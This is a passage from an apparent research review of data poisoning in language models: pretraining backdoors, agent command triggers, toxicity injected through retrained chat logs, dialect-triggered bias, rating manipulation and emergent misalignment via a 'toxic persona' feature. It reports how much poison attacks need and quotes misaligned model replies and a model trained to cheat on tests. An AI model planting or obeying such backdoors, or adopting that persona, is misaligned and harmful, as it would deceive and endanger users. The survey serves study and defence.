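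They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. That is 100 million poisoned tokens, about 240 times as many as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. They poisoned separate models for four goals. For three of these, a trigger was meant to make the model write gibberish, repeat a private prompt, or comply with harmful requests. The fourth was to teach the model a false belief or a preference for a product, without a trigger. They then fine-tuned every model on clean examples of helpful and safe replies, and afterward trained it on pairs of better and worse replies.

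Gibberish survived almost completely, with up to 100% of prompts producing it when the trigger was present. Models with more than a billion weights leaked more of their private prompts than clean models did under a hand-written extraction attack, and the planted beliefs and preferences also lasted. Compliance with harmful requests did not last, and a safety classifier found no consistent rise in unsafe replies. Instead, the trigger mostly made the model produce incoherent text. When the researchers asked for a xenophobic speech, the 7-billion-weight model accepted the request and then produced repetitive nonsense. They suggested that their models, trained on only 5% of the usual data for their type, may have been too weak to learn such a complex pattern.

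They also tried smaller amounts of poison for the gibberish goal, and the effect clearly persisted down to 0.001%. That is a million tokens, a little over twice the 420,000 that Souly and colleagues needed. The two studies therefore roughly agree about gibberish, and the larger amounts in the first study are weak evidence of how much an attacker needs.

Souly and colleagues did not put their 72 gibberish models through safety training. They tested persistence in smaller experiments, where most of the backdoors weakened. In Pythia, the German-switching backdoor reached nearly 100% success, and the success rate then fell slowly over at least 1,700 further steps of clean pretraining. The speed of the decline varied with how they had mixed in the poison, but with only three cases they drew no conclusion about why. In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned Llama on all the poisoned examples first,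 then on ordinary, harmless instructions. The success rate fell to nearly zero after 100,000 clean examples.

Training that directly opposes the planted behaviour weakens it much faster. To imitate safety training, the researchers fine-tuned the German-switching models on German questions with English answers. In GPT-3.5-turbo, 50 to 100 such examples cut the attack's success rate to below 30%, and in Pythia the full set brought it close to zero. In the Llama-3 and Qwen3 experiments in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, ordinary later training on clean pairs of better and worse replies also deactivated a harmful backdoor.

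Graf and colleagues found that most of the brand preference disappeared too. They fine-tuned their poisoned models on clean chat and safety data. Among models with 0.1% poison, the rise in the score for the attacker's brand changed as follows:

| Model size (weights) | Rise before fine-tuning (points) | Rise after fine-tuning (points) | Share of the effect that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
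| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

At lower poisoning rates, the initial effect on the largest model was similar or smaller, and somewhat more of it remained after fine-tuning, 18% at a rate of 0.01% and 21% at 0.001%. What remained was only two or three points in a test with 20 questions per pair of brands, which is hard to tell from noise. The comments without question-and-answer labels, which a filter would be least likely to notice, had no measurable effect on the largest model after fine-tuning.

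*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) found the opposite trend. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, then turned each into an agent that runs commands on a computer. Poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining tokens, or about 500,000 documents, and was meant to make the agent run an attacker's command after a trigger. The fine-tuning, preference training and final practice on checkable tasks all used clean data.

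In the largest model, the backdoor survived every stage. The researchers ran each test prompt 32 times and counted a success if the agent produced the harmful command at least once. With the more effective of two triggers, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of prompts in the model with 4 billion weights, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 13.1% at 0.6 billion. On a single try, the largest model produced the command about half the time. With the other trigger, the success rates over 32 tries were 10.5%, 4.0% and 2.1%, in the same order. Without a trigger, the models almost never produced the command, and they scored the same as clean models on ordinary tests.

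Later training data probably matters more than model size in explaining why larger models keep one kind of poison and lose another. Chat fine-tuning changes how a model answers many kinds of questions, including which of two products to recommend. Hu and colleagues' clean data taught their agents to use commands but contained nothing about what to do when the trigger appeared, so it did not remove the planted rule. This explanation is incomplete, because in the Llama result 100,000 harmless examples removed a backdoor without mentioning it. The studies also differ in model size and amount of poison, and nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

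The command backdoor needed far more than 250 documents. In smaller runs, Hu and colleagues tried 250 at all three model sizes, and the finished agents never ran the command. With 2,500 documents, the agents ran the command on at most 1.4% of prompts after 32 tries. With 50,000, a 1.7-billion-weight model reached 20.8%, but a 4-billion-weight model trained with the same trigger and more clean text reached only 0.8%. These were single runs, and repeats of one set-up elsewhere in the study ranged from 3.8% to 20%, so the threshold is uncertain, though still far above the one for gibberish.

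### Toxic output from poisoned pretraining data

No study here shows that a few hundred documents in pretraining data can make a finished chatbot abusive or willing to help with harmful requests. Poisoning with 250 documents reliably produced gibberish. Of these studies, only Zhang and colleagues poisoned pretraining data to get harmful replies from a safety-trained chatbot, and with 100 million poisoned tokens they got incoherent ones. The evidence that pretraining poison can survive safety training in a dangerous form comes from commands issued by an agent. Fine-tuning experiments provide the evidence that a small fixed number of examples can produce toxic output.

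The gap exists partly because testing for toxic backdoors is expensive. A model fresh from pretraining will continue a hateful text with more hate whether or not anyone has poisoned it, so researchers can't tell if a toxic backdoor has formed until they have finished pretraining and added safety training. Souly and colleagues gave this as their reason for using German. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) supports their reasoning with evidence that Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B often answered offensive prompts with toxic text before any instruction tuning, in some cases with a probability above 98%. The instruction-tuned versions still did so, but much less often.

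This could make a toxic backdoor either easier or harder to plant than a gibberish one. It could be easier because the model has already learned to write abuse from ordinary web text, so the poison only has to preserve that ability behind a trigger. It could be harder because safety training works directly against harmful replies, whereas hardly any clean data teaches a model not to write gibberish after a rare phrase. The failed jailbreak in 2024 supports the idea that it is harder. But that may not hold for commercial models, which are much larger than any tested in these experiments, because Hu and colleagues found that poisoning survived better in larger models. The largest model that Souly and colleagues trained from scratch had 13 billion weights. Hu and colleagues expect commercial models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs but could not afford to check.

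The amount of poisoned data needed to make a model abusive without a trigger is unknown. If it depends on the poisoned share of the dataset, as the work on general damage suggests, an attacker would need many more documents. Reaching 0.1% of a trillion-token dataset would take about 600,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used, while 250 would make up 0.00004%.

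## How does a chatbot learn abusive replies from poisoned conversations?

Researchers have measured how much poisoned data makes a chatbot abusive without a trigger when it is fine-tuned on conversations, but they have not measured this for pretraining. Most of the evidence comes from experiments that a Virginia Tech group published in 2023 and 2026.

### How a chatbot learns from a conversation

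Training software cuts a conversation into pairs. Each pair has a context *c*, the last few messages, and a response *r*, the message that came next. For one pair, Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues (2023), in *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots*, give an objective that amounts to

*L* = log *M*(*r*₁ | *c*) + log *M*(*r*₂ | *c*, *r*₁) + … + log *M*(*r*ₙ | *c*, *r*₁ … *r*ₙ₋₁)

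*r*₁ to *r*ₙ are the tokens of the response, and *M* is the probability the chatbot assigns to each one, given the context and the tokens before it. The program adjusts the weights to increase *L*, which makes the response more probable in that context. The calculation is the same as in pretraining, except that the sign is reversed and only the response's tokens are counted.

Suppose a customer of the teapot shop writes that a lid arrived cracked, and the response in the poisoned file is a sneer of three tokens. Before training, the chatbot might give those tokens probabilities of 0.001, 0.2 and 0.5, so the whole sneer has a probability of 0.0001 and *L* is −9.2. If training raises them to 0.05, 0.5 and 0.8, the sneer has a probability of 0.02, 200 times as high, and *L* is −3.9. Most of the increase comes from the first token, because the pretrained model rarely began a sneer but was already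 fairly likely to continue one. The probabilities of all possible first tokens add up to 1, so an apology becomes less likely.

The chatbot uses the same weights to reply to other complaints, so a customer with a chipped spout is now more likely to get a sneer too. What the chatbot learns also depends on the message before the toxic reply. It learns to abuse customers unprovoked when the sneer follows an ordinary complaint, and to answer insults with insults when the sneer follows an insult.

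### Why an attacker needs only one side of the conversation

When a developer retrains a chatbot on its conversations with users, as Microsoft did with Tay, an attacker posing as a user cannot write the chatbot's replies. This looks like a severe restriction, since the attacker wants to change those replies.

In the retraining scheme that Weeks and colleagues studied, the software discards every pair of context and response in which the chatbot wrote the response, because training a chatbot on its own replies would reinforce its mistakes. It keeps the pairs in which a user wrote the response and the chatbot's message is part of the context. The chatbot therefore learns to talk the way its users do.

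If the chatbot forecasts light rain and the attacker replies with an insult, the exchange becomes a poisoned training example that pairs a polite context with a toxic response. After retraining, the chatbot takes the attacker's role when a customer sends a polite message, so it is more likely to reply with an insult. If the attacker keeps sending insults, the context, which covered three messages in these experiments, fills with earlier insults, and the chatbot also learns to answer abuse with abuse.

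Ordinary users can poison the data in the same way without meaning to. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022), Ju, Xu and colleagues examined messages that the public had sent to BlenderBot 3, a Meta chatbot. Paid raters judged 31% of the messages to be of poor quality, and 42% of those to be rude or inappropriate. A developer who retrained on these messages without filtering them would therefore be using a rude or inappropriate response in about 13% of the examples.

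Ju and colleagues found that it helps to judge users by their whole record. They trained a safety classifier on labels from users, half of whom were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time. The classifier's error rate was 31% without filtering, 19% after they removed suspicious messages one by one, and 12% when they also removed users with too many suspicious messages. But when trolls sent only hard-to-spot abuse and labelled it safe, the combined method had a 28% error rate, compared with 21% without filtering. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) describes a plan to filter by user before training on the chatbot's conversations.

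### Two chatbots retrained on poisoned conversations

Weeks and colleagues measured the effect on two chatbots that are tiny by current standards. They built the first, DD-BART, by training a language model with 140 million weights on about 13,000 everyday dialogues. The second was a version of Facebook's BlenderBot with 400 million weights, which its developers had fine-tuned on conversations chosen to show empathy, knowledge and personality.

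The researchers used other chatbots as the users, because using real people would have been costly and ethically questionable. They generated 24,000 conversations of ten messages for each chatbot, and in some of them a malicious program sent insults. The injection rate is the percentage of conversations with at least one toxic message. In the indiscriminate attack, every message from the malicious program in those conversations was toxic. The researchers used 60,000 context-response pairs in each retraining run, tested each run on 1,000 polite and 1,000 toxic inputs, and averaged the results of five runs.

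They tried three sources of insults: a collection of abusive tweets, a general language model with instructions to be rude, and a chatbot that they had trained on toxic Reddit comments. The Reddit-trained chatbot did the most damage on polite inputs. With its insults, the response toxicity rates were:

| Injection rate (conversations) | DD-BART, polite inputs | DD-BART, toxic inputs | BlenderBot, polite inputs | BlenderBot, toxic inputs |
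|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.64% | 0.04% | 0.58% |
| 1% | 0.12% | 9.58% | 0.20% | 4.64% |
| 5% | 0.58% | 20.74% | 1.14% | 17.24% |
| 10% | 3.42% | 37.80% | 2.66% | 24.38% |
| 20% | 12.22% | 52.90% | 5.60% | 34.18% |
| 30% | 21.98% | 60.52% | 7.60% | 40.06% |
| 40% | 35.40% | 66.54% | 8.70% | 42.88% |

At an injection rate of 1%, up to 600 of the 60,000 responses were toxic, yet polite inputs almost never got abusive replies. A few dozen poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in Llama. The comparison is rough because the models are so different, but it supports the expectation that an attack without a trigger needs more poison. Weeks and colleagues kept the dataset size fixed, so we cannot tell from their results whether the share of poison or the number of poisoned examples matters more.

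Insults that suited the conversation worked much better than random ones. At an injection rate of 30%, DD-BART gave toxic replies to 1.52% of polite inputs when poisoned with random abusive tweets, and to 21.98% when poisoned with the Reddit-trained chatbot's insults. The researchers think that a model learns a toxic reply more easily when the reply fits the context. A random insult has little to do with the message before it, so the model has little basis for predicting it.

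Earlier polite training is also hard to overcome. Even after the researchers fine-tuned the Reddit-trained chatbot on nothing but 249,000 toxic pairs, it gave toxic replies to polite inputs only 40% of the time. They had to generate several replies and pick out the most toxic.

BlenderBot resisted poisoning better than DD-BART on polite inputs, and Weeks and colleagues suspect its empathetic training data helped. The two chatbots also differed in size and training settings, so the experiment cannot separate these possible causes.

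All these rates are probably too low. The researchers tuned their toxicity classifier to avoid false alarms. On a test set of Wikipedia comments, it had a precision of 95.8% and a recall of 65.9%. If its precision and recall were the same on chatbot replies, the measured 21.98% would mean a true rate of about 32% (21.98 × 0.958 ÷ 0.659).

The attack worked much better on toxic inputs. With 1% of conversations poisoned, DD-BART's rate of toxic replies to them rose from 0.64% to 9.58%. The researchers had chosen these inputs to be provocative, taking them from Reddit threads in which a toxic comment had received a toxic answer. The training data probably matters too. The simulated users were polite, so the clean data contained few civil answers to insults that could counteract the poison. An insult then works somewhat like a trigger, except that any angry customer can supply one.

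### Planting a backdoor from one side

To plant a backdoor through conversation, the attacker sends a harmless message that contains the trigger, waits for the chatbot's reply, and then sends an insult. The chatbot's polite reply therefore separates the trigger from the insult, which may be one reason backdoors were harder to plant this way than in experiments where the attacker wrote the whole example.

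When the insults were varied, the backdoor hardly worked in either chatbot at an injection rate of 1%. At 10%, DD-BART gave toxic replies to 74.8% of inputs with the trigger and 1.3% of those without it, and at 30% to 89.6% and 3.3%. The same attack never got BlenderBot above 8.1%. But when Weeks and colleagues used a toxic chatbot that repeated itself more often, BlenderBot gave toxic replies to 70.6% of inputs with the trigger at a 10% injection rate and 99.5% at 30%, and to less than 0.6% of inputs without it. Repetition makes the link between the trigger and the insults easier to learn, but it also leaves near-duplicates in the data that a developer can search for.

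### Poisoning a larger model with safety training

Neither of those chatbots had the kind of safety training that current models get. In *Optimus*, mainly a study of a defence, Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) also attacked LLaMA-2-Chat, a safety-trained Meta model from 2023 with 7 billion weights. They compared LLaMA-2-Chat with BlenderBot and BART, the language model underneath DD-BART.

This time the researchers mixed toxic pairs directly into the fine-tuning sets, so the injection rate is the percentage of pairs that are toxic, not the percentage of conversations. The clean pairs came from PersonaChat, a collection of small talk between paid participants who each played an assigned character. In the offensive set, 12,000 of 40,000 pairs (30%) contained insults, threats, hate speech or similar abuse. In the other set, 2,200 of 22,000 pairs (10%) were toxic in subtler ways: the reply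 agrees with a toxic statement, expresses a prejudice about a group, or overlooks signs that the user may be at risk of self-harm. The table gives response toxicity rates on inputs drawn from the same kinds of toxic conversation.

| Chatbot | Offensive, no poison | Offensive, 30% poison | Subtler, no poison | Subtler, 10% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot | 4.6% | 14.2% | 13.1% | 69.9% |
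| BART | 2.5% | 22.8% | 10.0% | 79.8% |
| LLaMA-2-Chat | 8.8% | 50.8% | 13.1% | 59.6% |

Safety training did not protect LLaMA-2-Chat, which picked up more open abuse than the two smaller models, though less of the subtler kind. The researchers fine-tuned it differently, training only a small set of added weights, so the difference in results may not be due to size or safety training. Their classifiers caught only about 60% of toxic replies in validation, which suggests that the true rates are higher.

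Subtler toxicity spread further, even though it was injected at a third of the rate. The researchers do not explain this, but many of the replies in the subtler set agreed with a toxic statement. A friendly chatbot already tends to agree with people, so it may need little training to agree with toxic statements too.

Toxicity stayed near zero on polite inputs in all three models trained on the 2026 data. In the 2023 experiments, DD-BART, which is BART with some everyday dialogue added, was toxic on 22% of polite inputs at an injection rate of 30%. The difference is probably due to the contexts paired with the toxic responses. The 2023 attackers insulted a polite chatbot, so many toxic responses followed polite contexts. In the 2026 data, the toxic responses kept their original contexts, which were mostly provocations, prejudiced remarks or signs of distress. The models learned to be toxic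 in those contexts and stayed polite in small talk.

### Who receives the abuse

Both studies suggest that a poisoned chatbot will mostly abuse people who provoke it. A manager who tests the teapot chatbot with twenty courteous questions may therefore see nothing wrong. After release, some customers will be angry about broken crockery, and the chatbot will reply with abuse. In a group chat, one troublemaker can provoke abusive replies that everyone else sees.

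A poisoned chatbot can also give toxic replies to users who have done nothing to provoke it. In the *Optimus* tests, some inputs labelled "toxic" were not abusive. They included messages from people in distress, and the toxic reply was one that ignored the danger. A bad reply may harm these users most.

The "polite" inputs in both studies came from PersonaChat's small talk about hobbies and jobs, which leaves out most subjects that people argue about. In *Why So Toxic?*, Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2022) sent comments from the politics board of the web forum 4chan to a small version of BlenderBot that had not been deliberately poisoned. It gave toxic replies to 11.3% of the toxic comments and 7.3% of the others (calculated from their results). Many of the harmless comments that drew toxic replies mentioned race, gender or politics. A classifier decided which comments were harmless,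 so it may have missed some veiled abuse. Even so, a near-zero rate of toxic replies to small talk is weak evidence that a chatbot will respond safely to a polite question about immigration.

An attacker can also choose who gets the abuse without using a trigger word. Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) used a dialect as the trigger in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* They generated prompts in African American Vernacular English, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak, and paired them with replies that expressed racist stereotypes. They mixed 4 to 200 of these examples into about 4,000 or 15,000 ordinary instructions and fine-tuned four small models on the mixture. They then gave the models the same test prompts in the dialect and in standard American English, and scored the replies with a toxicity classifier.

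The results reported by Abbas and colleagues are much less regular than their conclusions. They conclude that even minimal poisoning makes replies to the dialect significantly more toxic, that replies to standard English are comparatively unaffected, and that larger models are more susceptible. With 200 poisoned examples among 15,000 clean ones, the toxicity score for dialect prompts rose from 0.6 to 66.1 in a Llama model with 1 billion weights. With the same data, the version with 3 billion weights scored 2.4, compared with 5.3 without poison. This larger model scored below its unpoisoned level in four of the six poisoned settings. The smaller model's score for standard English rose from 0.3 to 11.5 at the highest poisoning rate.

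In both Llama models and in Mistral 7B, replies to prompts in the dialect scored higher than replies to standard English in all six poisoned settings, though the size of the gap varied. Mistral's score for the dialect rose from 1.0 to between 5.5 and 20.0. The fourth model, Qwen, showed little effect except in one setting, and it sometimes answered in Chinese, which lowered its score. The researchers report one figure per setting and don't report how much results varied between repeated runs, so some of the increases may be noise.

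They also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to check replies to dialect prompts for stereotypes. It found them in up to 72% of the larger Llama's replies, and found stereotypes even in settings where the toxicity score was low. A reply can treat a customer as lazy or criminal in polite words, and a shop that monitors only a toxicity score would miss it.

The poisoned Llama models also wrote racial slurs on request. The unpoisoned versions refused, and the poisoned examples contained no slurs. Abbas and colleagues think the poison weakened the models' safeguards, but earlier research they cite found that fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken safeguards.

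### How far the results carry over to current chatbots

Chatbots still learn from context-response pairs in the same way, but the percentages from small, older models are a poor guide to current products, the largest of which have far more weights and more safety training. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, larger models were generally easier to poison, but the larger versions of Google's Gemma-2 were probably harder. The 2023 results seem repeatable. When Cheruvu and colleagues reran an indiscriminate attack on DD-BART with the original code, the model gave toxic replies to 13.8% of polite inputs and 54.8% of toxic ones, compared with 18.7% and 56.8% in 2023. The two teams had some researchers in common, though.

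Many companies still collect the kind of data this attack needs. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Grok all train on consumers' conversations unless the user opts out, according to Engadget's *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (September 2026), and Meta gives US users no way to opt out. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), an analysis of 28 policy documents, found that six chatbot developers train on both users' messages and chatbots' replies. Business customers often have different terms. For example, Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) excludes commercial services and use of its API.

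These policies do not describe how the companies train on the conversations, which affects whether the 2023 attack would work. That attack relies on the chatbot learning to imitate its users' messages. If a provider trains only on replies that people have rated highly, a user's insult is part of the context, and the chatbot is not trained to imitate it. OpenAI appears to use ratings for at least some of its data. According to Cnews.cz's *Vaši konverzaci s ChatGPT čtou stovky externích lidí*, which relays reporting by 404 Media, outside contractors read real ChatGPT conversations, grade the replies and describe their weaknesses.

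Users can still influence training through their own ratings. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied a user who can only write prompts and click thumbs up or down. The user gets the model to produce a false answer some of the time and approves it whenever it appears. They simulated this on a model with 7 billion weights, using 2,000 ratings, 10% of them malicious. In a two-option test about an invented animal, the model chose the false statement 65% of the time, up from 5%. In a test with false financial news, adding 100 malicious ratings to 10,000 ordinary ones raised the success rate to 73%, from 34% without poisoning.

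The effect was much weaker when the model had to write its own answer. With 2,000 ratings, the model went back to telling the truth about the animal, though it wrote insecure code in 60% of programming answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen what a model can already do than to overwrite what it knows. That might apply to abuse, but an attacker would first have to get a safety-trained model to write something abusive that the attacker could then approve. The researchers tested only false facts, fake news and insecure code.

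Everyday conversations may also corrupt the notes that some assistants keep about their users, even without an attacker. *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (2026) introduces a test for this.

The experiments most closely match the situation of a small developer who fine-tunes an open model on conversations from a forum, a shared dataset or its own customer logs. Such a developer may copy users' messages directly and may have no staff to read them. But the highest rates of abuse in the experiments came from data in which 10% to 40% of the conversations or pairs were toxic, and a developer who read a sample before training would probably notice that much.

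## How can narrow bad data make a model harmful on unrelated subjects?

In the experiments on poisoned conversations, chatbots learned the kind of abuse in their training data, but a model can also become harmful on subjects that its training data never touched. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow bad data. They call a reply misaligned if it goes against the developers' intentions in a way that could hurt people, such as by giving dangerous advice, praising Nazis or calling for humanity to be enslaved.

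### Insecure code and malicious answers

The research group Truthful AI came across the effect while studying whether models can describe their own behaviour. According to Quanta Magazine (2025), they fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of risky choices, such as taking a 50% chance of $100 over a guaranteed $50. The model then described its own approach as "bold" and "risk-seeking", although the data never used words like "risk". Next, they tried fine-tuning on insecure code.

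Jan Betley and colleagues published the result in February 2025, and a later version appeared in *Nature* in January 2026. According to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, they fine-tuned GPT-4o and an open coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder, on 6,000 code examples with security flaws. The users in these examples did not ask for flaws, and the assistant did not warn about them. The researchers then asked the models open questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make money quickly. Another language model scored each reply from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. A reply counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish.

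According to Scimex's *AIs behaving badly*, the fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code about 80% of the time and gave misaligned answers to 20% of the unrelated questions. The original model gave no misaligned answers. Science Media Centre Spain's *Study warns that misaligned AI models can spread harmful behaviours* quotes a reply to someone who was fed up with their husband: "having him killed could be a fresh start." GPT-4.1, a newer model, gave misaligned answers 50% of the time, according to Pulzo's *Investigan el comportamiento de la IA por sugerir matar maridos*.

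*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control models that Betley and colleagues also trained. One learned from secure answers to coding requests. The other learned from the same insecure answers as before, but the users asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Neither became broadly misaligned, so flawed code alone does not cause the effect. Betley and colleagues reasoned that a well-meaning assistant could have written the code for the security course, whereas slipping flaws into a customer's program suggests bad intentions. Fine-tuning alone does not cause the effect either, since *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) cites evidence that harmless versions of the same datasets do not produce comparable misalignment.

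### The toxic persona feature

The leading explanation comes from OpenAI. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) begins by showing that the effect extends beyond code. In eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, the researchers had GPT-4o generate 6,000 questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Training GPT-4o on any set of wrong answers made it broadly misaligned, while training it on correct answers did not. After training on bad car-maintenance advice, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. A version of GPT-4o without safety training reacted in much the same way, so the cause is not simply that fine-tuning weakens learned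 refusals.

Wang and colleagues then compared the model's internal state before and after fine-tuning. While a model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Single numbers in the list rarely have a clear meaning, so the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is called a feature, and many features correspond to a recognisable topic or style. This dictionary had 2.1 million features, and 64 of them were active for each token. The comparison had five steps:

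1. They ran 44 test questions through the model before and after fine-tuning and averaged the activity of each feature.
2. They ranked the features by how much their activity had risen and took about 1,000 from the top.
3. They steered the model with each of these features. Steering replaces the activations *h* at one layer with *h* + α*d*, where *d* is the feature's direction and α is the strength. A positive α turns the feature up and a negative α turns it down.
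4. They kept the ten features that had the strongest effect on misalignment while leaving at least 90% of replies coherent.
5. They read the texts in which those ten features were most active, to find out what each one represents.

The feature with the strongest effect is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as wartime pilots joking about the buildings they had fired at. It is also active on jailbreak prompts that tell a model to play an unscrupulous character. The researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Turning it up in the original GPT-4o produced replies in the style of a comically evil character, and turning it down in the misaligned models suppressed the misalignment. Several of the other nine features represent sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice.

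In pretraining, a model learns to predict the words of many kinds of people, including villains and cynics. Suppose it is then fine-tuned on examples of an assistant giving bad advice about brakes. Someone who gives bad advice on purpose would probably write such answers, so fine-tuning can lower the training penalty by making the model's replies more like that person's. Such a person also gives bad advice about money, marriage and medicine, so the harm spreads to subjects that were not in the data.

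A model trained on bad advice about brakes usually becomes misaligned more broadly, although in principle it could learn to give bad advice about brakes and nothing else. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes research suggesting why. Different bad datasets push models toward the same general direction of misalignment, and this broad solution reaches a lower training penalty and is more stable than one confined to the task.

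Another experiment supports the idea that the character exists before fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, for giving wrong answers. A reward is a single number, so the training gave the model no examples of harmful text to copy. It still became misaligned, and in its reasoning it sometimes referred to playing a "bad boy" persona.

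The toxic persona feature also helps to predict which models will misbehave. Its rise during fine-tuning separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the researchers' comparison, but this evidence is weaker because they had used some of the same models to find the feature. The feature's rise in models that scored 0% on the misalignment test is more convincing. It became clearly more active when only 5% of the training data was bad. It also rose in a GPT-4o that the researchers had trained to cheat on programming tasks, and that model was more deceptive in other tests. The feature might therefore serve as an early warning when someone scans a model for signs of poisoning.

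### Tracing the features to web pages

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on four models with public weights. They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and compared it with a copy trained on good advice on the same subject. This comparison cancels out changes that come from the subject alone. The bad advice raised the activity of features for jailbreak characters, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play, and lowered the activity of features for refusal, empathetic language and the model's identity as an assistant.

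The researchers then turned up one feature at a time in the copies trained on good advice, which were still well behaved. The table compares the misalignment rates after fine-tuning on bad advice to the highest rate from steering with a single feature.

| Model | Misaligned replies after fine-tuning on bad advice (range over three fields) | Misaligned replies after steering with the strongest feature |
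|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 25.4%–35.0% | 62.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16.7%–27.5% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.9%–27.1% | 24.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.7%–26.7% | 16.3% |

The 62% comes from one feature in one model. That feature is active on attempts to switch an assistant into an "uncensored" or "evil" mode. Most features had a much smaller effect. Of the 126 features the researchers picked by hand, 25 caused misalignment. Features picked at random almost never did, which suggests that the effect depends on what a feature represents.

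To find out where the features come from, Vetter and colleagues passed a million web pages from the Dolma 3 dataset through the models and looked at the pages that activated each feature most strongly. Some features responded to pages about villains, manipulation and domination, many of them fan pages about fictional characters. Others responded to mockery or cynical criticism on any subject, often in blogs and opinion pieces. The models' makers have not published their pretraining data, so Dolma 3 is a stand-in. The method also shows only which pages activate a feature, and nobody has yet removed such pages from a pretraining set to see whether the feature still forms.

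Fine-tuning on these pages did not make the models reliably misaligned. The researchers turned the pages into question-and-answer pairs, cleaning up the formatting but keeping the human text. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that gave incoherent replies 32% of the time. When GPT-4o-mini wrote pairs inspired by the same pages, the rate reached 10.4% in Gemma 3, with fewer than 10% incoherent replies. Pairs inspired by random pages produced a rate of 4.0% under the same conditions, so both the villainous content and either the form or the machine-written style contributed. One interpretation the researchers offer is that fine-tuning attaches an existing character to the role of assistant, and that machine-written examples do this efficiently.

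### Persona-model collapse

If the persona account is the full explanation, a misaligned model has switched characters but can still play all the others. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that harmful fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to represent characters and keep them distinct. They consider the two accounts compatible, since a model could become both more villainous and worse at playing characters.

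The researchers first fine-tuned four models on the original insecure code. On a 100-point alignment scale, GPT-4.1 fell from 93.3 to 41.9, while a copy trained on secure code scored 93.6. The researchers then told each model to play 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants, and to answer a 30-item questionnaire about moral views on a scale from 0 to 5. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 for 19% of its answers before training on insecure code and 73% afterwards. All four models also became less consistent when they answered the same question repeatedly as the same character.

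A general loss of ability does not explain this. The insecure-code models showed no detectable drop on a broad knowledge test, and GPT-4o made no mistakes in 300 simple look-up tasks that used the same answer format. However, fine-tuning on secure code also raised GPT-4o's share of extreme answers, to 48%, and caused much of the loss of consistency. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore accounts for a large part of the effect, and the harmful data adds to it.

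Costa and Vicente also examined the activations of Qwen3-235B, an open model, as it took on 1,000 characters. They calculated the participation ratio, which measures how many directions the differences between characters spread over:

PR = (Σλ)² ÷ Σλ²

Each λ is the amount of variation along one independent direction. PR is 10 when the variation is spread equally over ten directions and 1 when it all lies in one. Shifting every character equally toward a villain would leave PR unchanged, so a fall in PR suggests a change beyond a uniform shift. At the final layer, the insecure-code model's PR was 10.5% below the original's, a drop about 7 percentage points larger than the secure-code model's. Averaged over all 94 layers, however, the difference between the two was only about half a percentage point, and the researchers trained each version once.

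The evidence for collapse is thinner than the evidence for the persona account, and collapse does not easily explain why turning down a single feature can bring a model back to nearly normal behaviour. But it does fit one result that a simple switch of character does not explain. The original models gave care and fairness low ratings in the questionnaire when they played toxic characters, while most of the insecure-code models, playing no character, rated almost everything highly, including care and fairness.

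### Poison without an abusive word

Poisoned training data can therefore lead a model to give toxic replies even if the data contains no insults, threats or slurs. The supplier who wants to sabotage the teapot shop's chatbot could plant polite but wrong answers about which glazes are safe to drink from. A filter that looks for abuse would not catch them, and after training the chatbot might give dangerous advice to a customer who mentions a divorce.

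Vetter and colleagues' experiment comes close to testing this. The makers of their training data had already removed overtly harmful answers and any that safety classifiers flagged, but the remaining advice still produced misalignment rates of 17% to 35%. Wang and colleagues warn that wrong but innocent-looking data could get past safeguards against malicious training data.

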